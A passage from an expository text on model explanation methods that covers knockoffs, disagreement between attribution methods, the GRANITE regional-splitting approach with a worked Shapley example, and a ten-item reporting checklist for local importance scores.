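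When there is no experiment, conditional association can suggest what to test. Model-X knockoffs, for example, give each feature an artificial copy and select only features that clearly outperform their copies, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. Raskutti and colleagues compared knockoffs with other methods on 461 tumours of two types, using 300 molecular measurements. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the fitted forest's predicted probability changed sharply at a certain level of the protein. Knockoffs found no sign that the protein added information beyond the other measurements. For one microRNA, a small regulatory molecule, knockoffs gave high importance, but the forest's predicted probability barely changed with its level.

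A biologist looking for leads that don't just duplicate other measurements has more reason to follow up the microRNA. The result for beta-catenin is weaker evidence, because a method can also miss a feature when there is too little data. The typical measurement in this data set had a correlation of 0.72 with at least one other, which makes the contributions of correlated measurements hard to separate.

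### Reading a disagreement

Analysts who run several methods will usually find that the results disagree. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Results can also conflict within a single method. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to an average could reverse the signs of most features.

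Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace such disagreements to two sources, which are interactions between features and dependence among them. Their example is

f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4

Here x_1 is normally distributed around 0, and x_2 and x_3 are each −1 or 1, equally often. The fourth feature, x_4, is normally distributed around x_3 with variance 1, so a high x_4 suggests that x_3 is 1. In the example case, all four features equal 1.

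The interaction makes the score of x_1 depend on when it enters. Under the interventional value function, x_1 adds 0 when it comes first, because x_2 averages out to zero, and 3 when it comes last, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The dependence between x_3 and x_4 affects x_4, which adds 2 on its own under the interventional value function and about 2.76 under the conditional one. The extra 0.76 is the expected value of x_3 given that x_4 is 1.

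GRANITE divides the data into regions where these differences are small. Among cases with x_2 = 1, the first term is 3x_1, so x_1 gets 3 whichever way the analyst scores it. Among cases with x_3 = 1, the fourth feature is independent of the others, and the interventional and conditional scores agree.

Herbinger and colleagues tried this on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. Splitting the data into working and non-working days separated days with rush-hour peaks from days with an afternoon peak. One split left 26% to 30% of the disagreement that interactions caused in local scores. Three levels of splits, which create at most eight regions, left 3% to 4%. For local disagreement caused by dependence, 11% to 16% remained. The method works less well when effects change gradually, because it needs many regions. It also doesn't address differences that come from the path, such as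 those between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley.

Splitting the data is a good way to find out why two methods disagree, but the scores they then agree on measure importance within each subset rather than over the whole data set. In the example, x_4 scored 2 or 2.76 over the whole data set, but both scores are 0 among cases with x_3 = 1, because the average of x_4 there is already 1. The danger is clearer with the redlining bank. If its applicants are split by district, every method scores every feature zero, because the model treats everyone in a district alike. The methods no longer disagree about race, but their scores no longer show evidence of redlining either.

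Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement between two methods. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures the approximation error of each. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. The methods may still differ in how they combine changes, as integrated gradients and baseline Shapley do. If they also combine changes the same way, their exact scores must be equal, and any remaining gap is an error in one of the calculations.

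### What authors should report

Readers can follow this procedure only if authors state their choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use local scores and illustrate it with TreeSHAP scores for a credit-risk model.

| What to state | Their example |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of the table |
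| The baseline or reference cases | 1,000 training cases |
| The value function or the way inputs are altered | Interventional |
| The path or the way sets of features are chosen | TreeSHAP's exact algorithm |
| Which axioms the method satisfies | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others |
| Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact, no sampling error |
| Results of sanity checks | Scores differ from those of a randomized model |
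| A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity adds noise to the input and compares the change in the model's output that the scores imply with the actual change. The example doesn't meet the checklist's standard because it gives no measure of stability. Its claim of no sampling error holds only for the particular 1,000 reference cases, since another 1,000 would give slightly different scores.

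These are small faults in a useful proposal, but it has a larger gap: none of the ten items covers the decision the scores are meant to inform. An auditor could complete the checklist for the redlining bank, choose the interventional value function, disclose that choice, and still report that race has an importance of zero.
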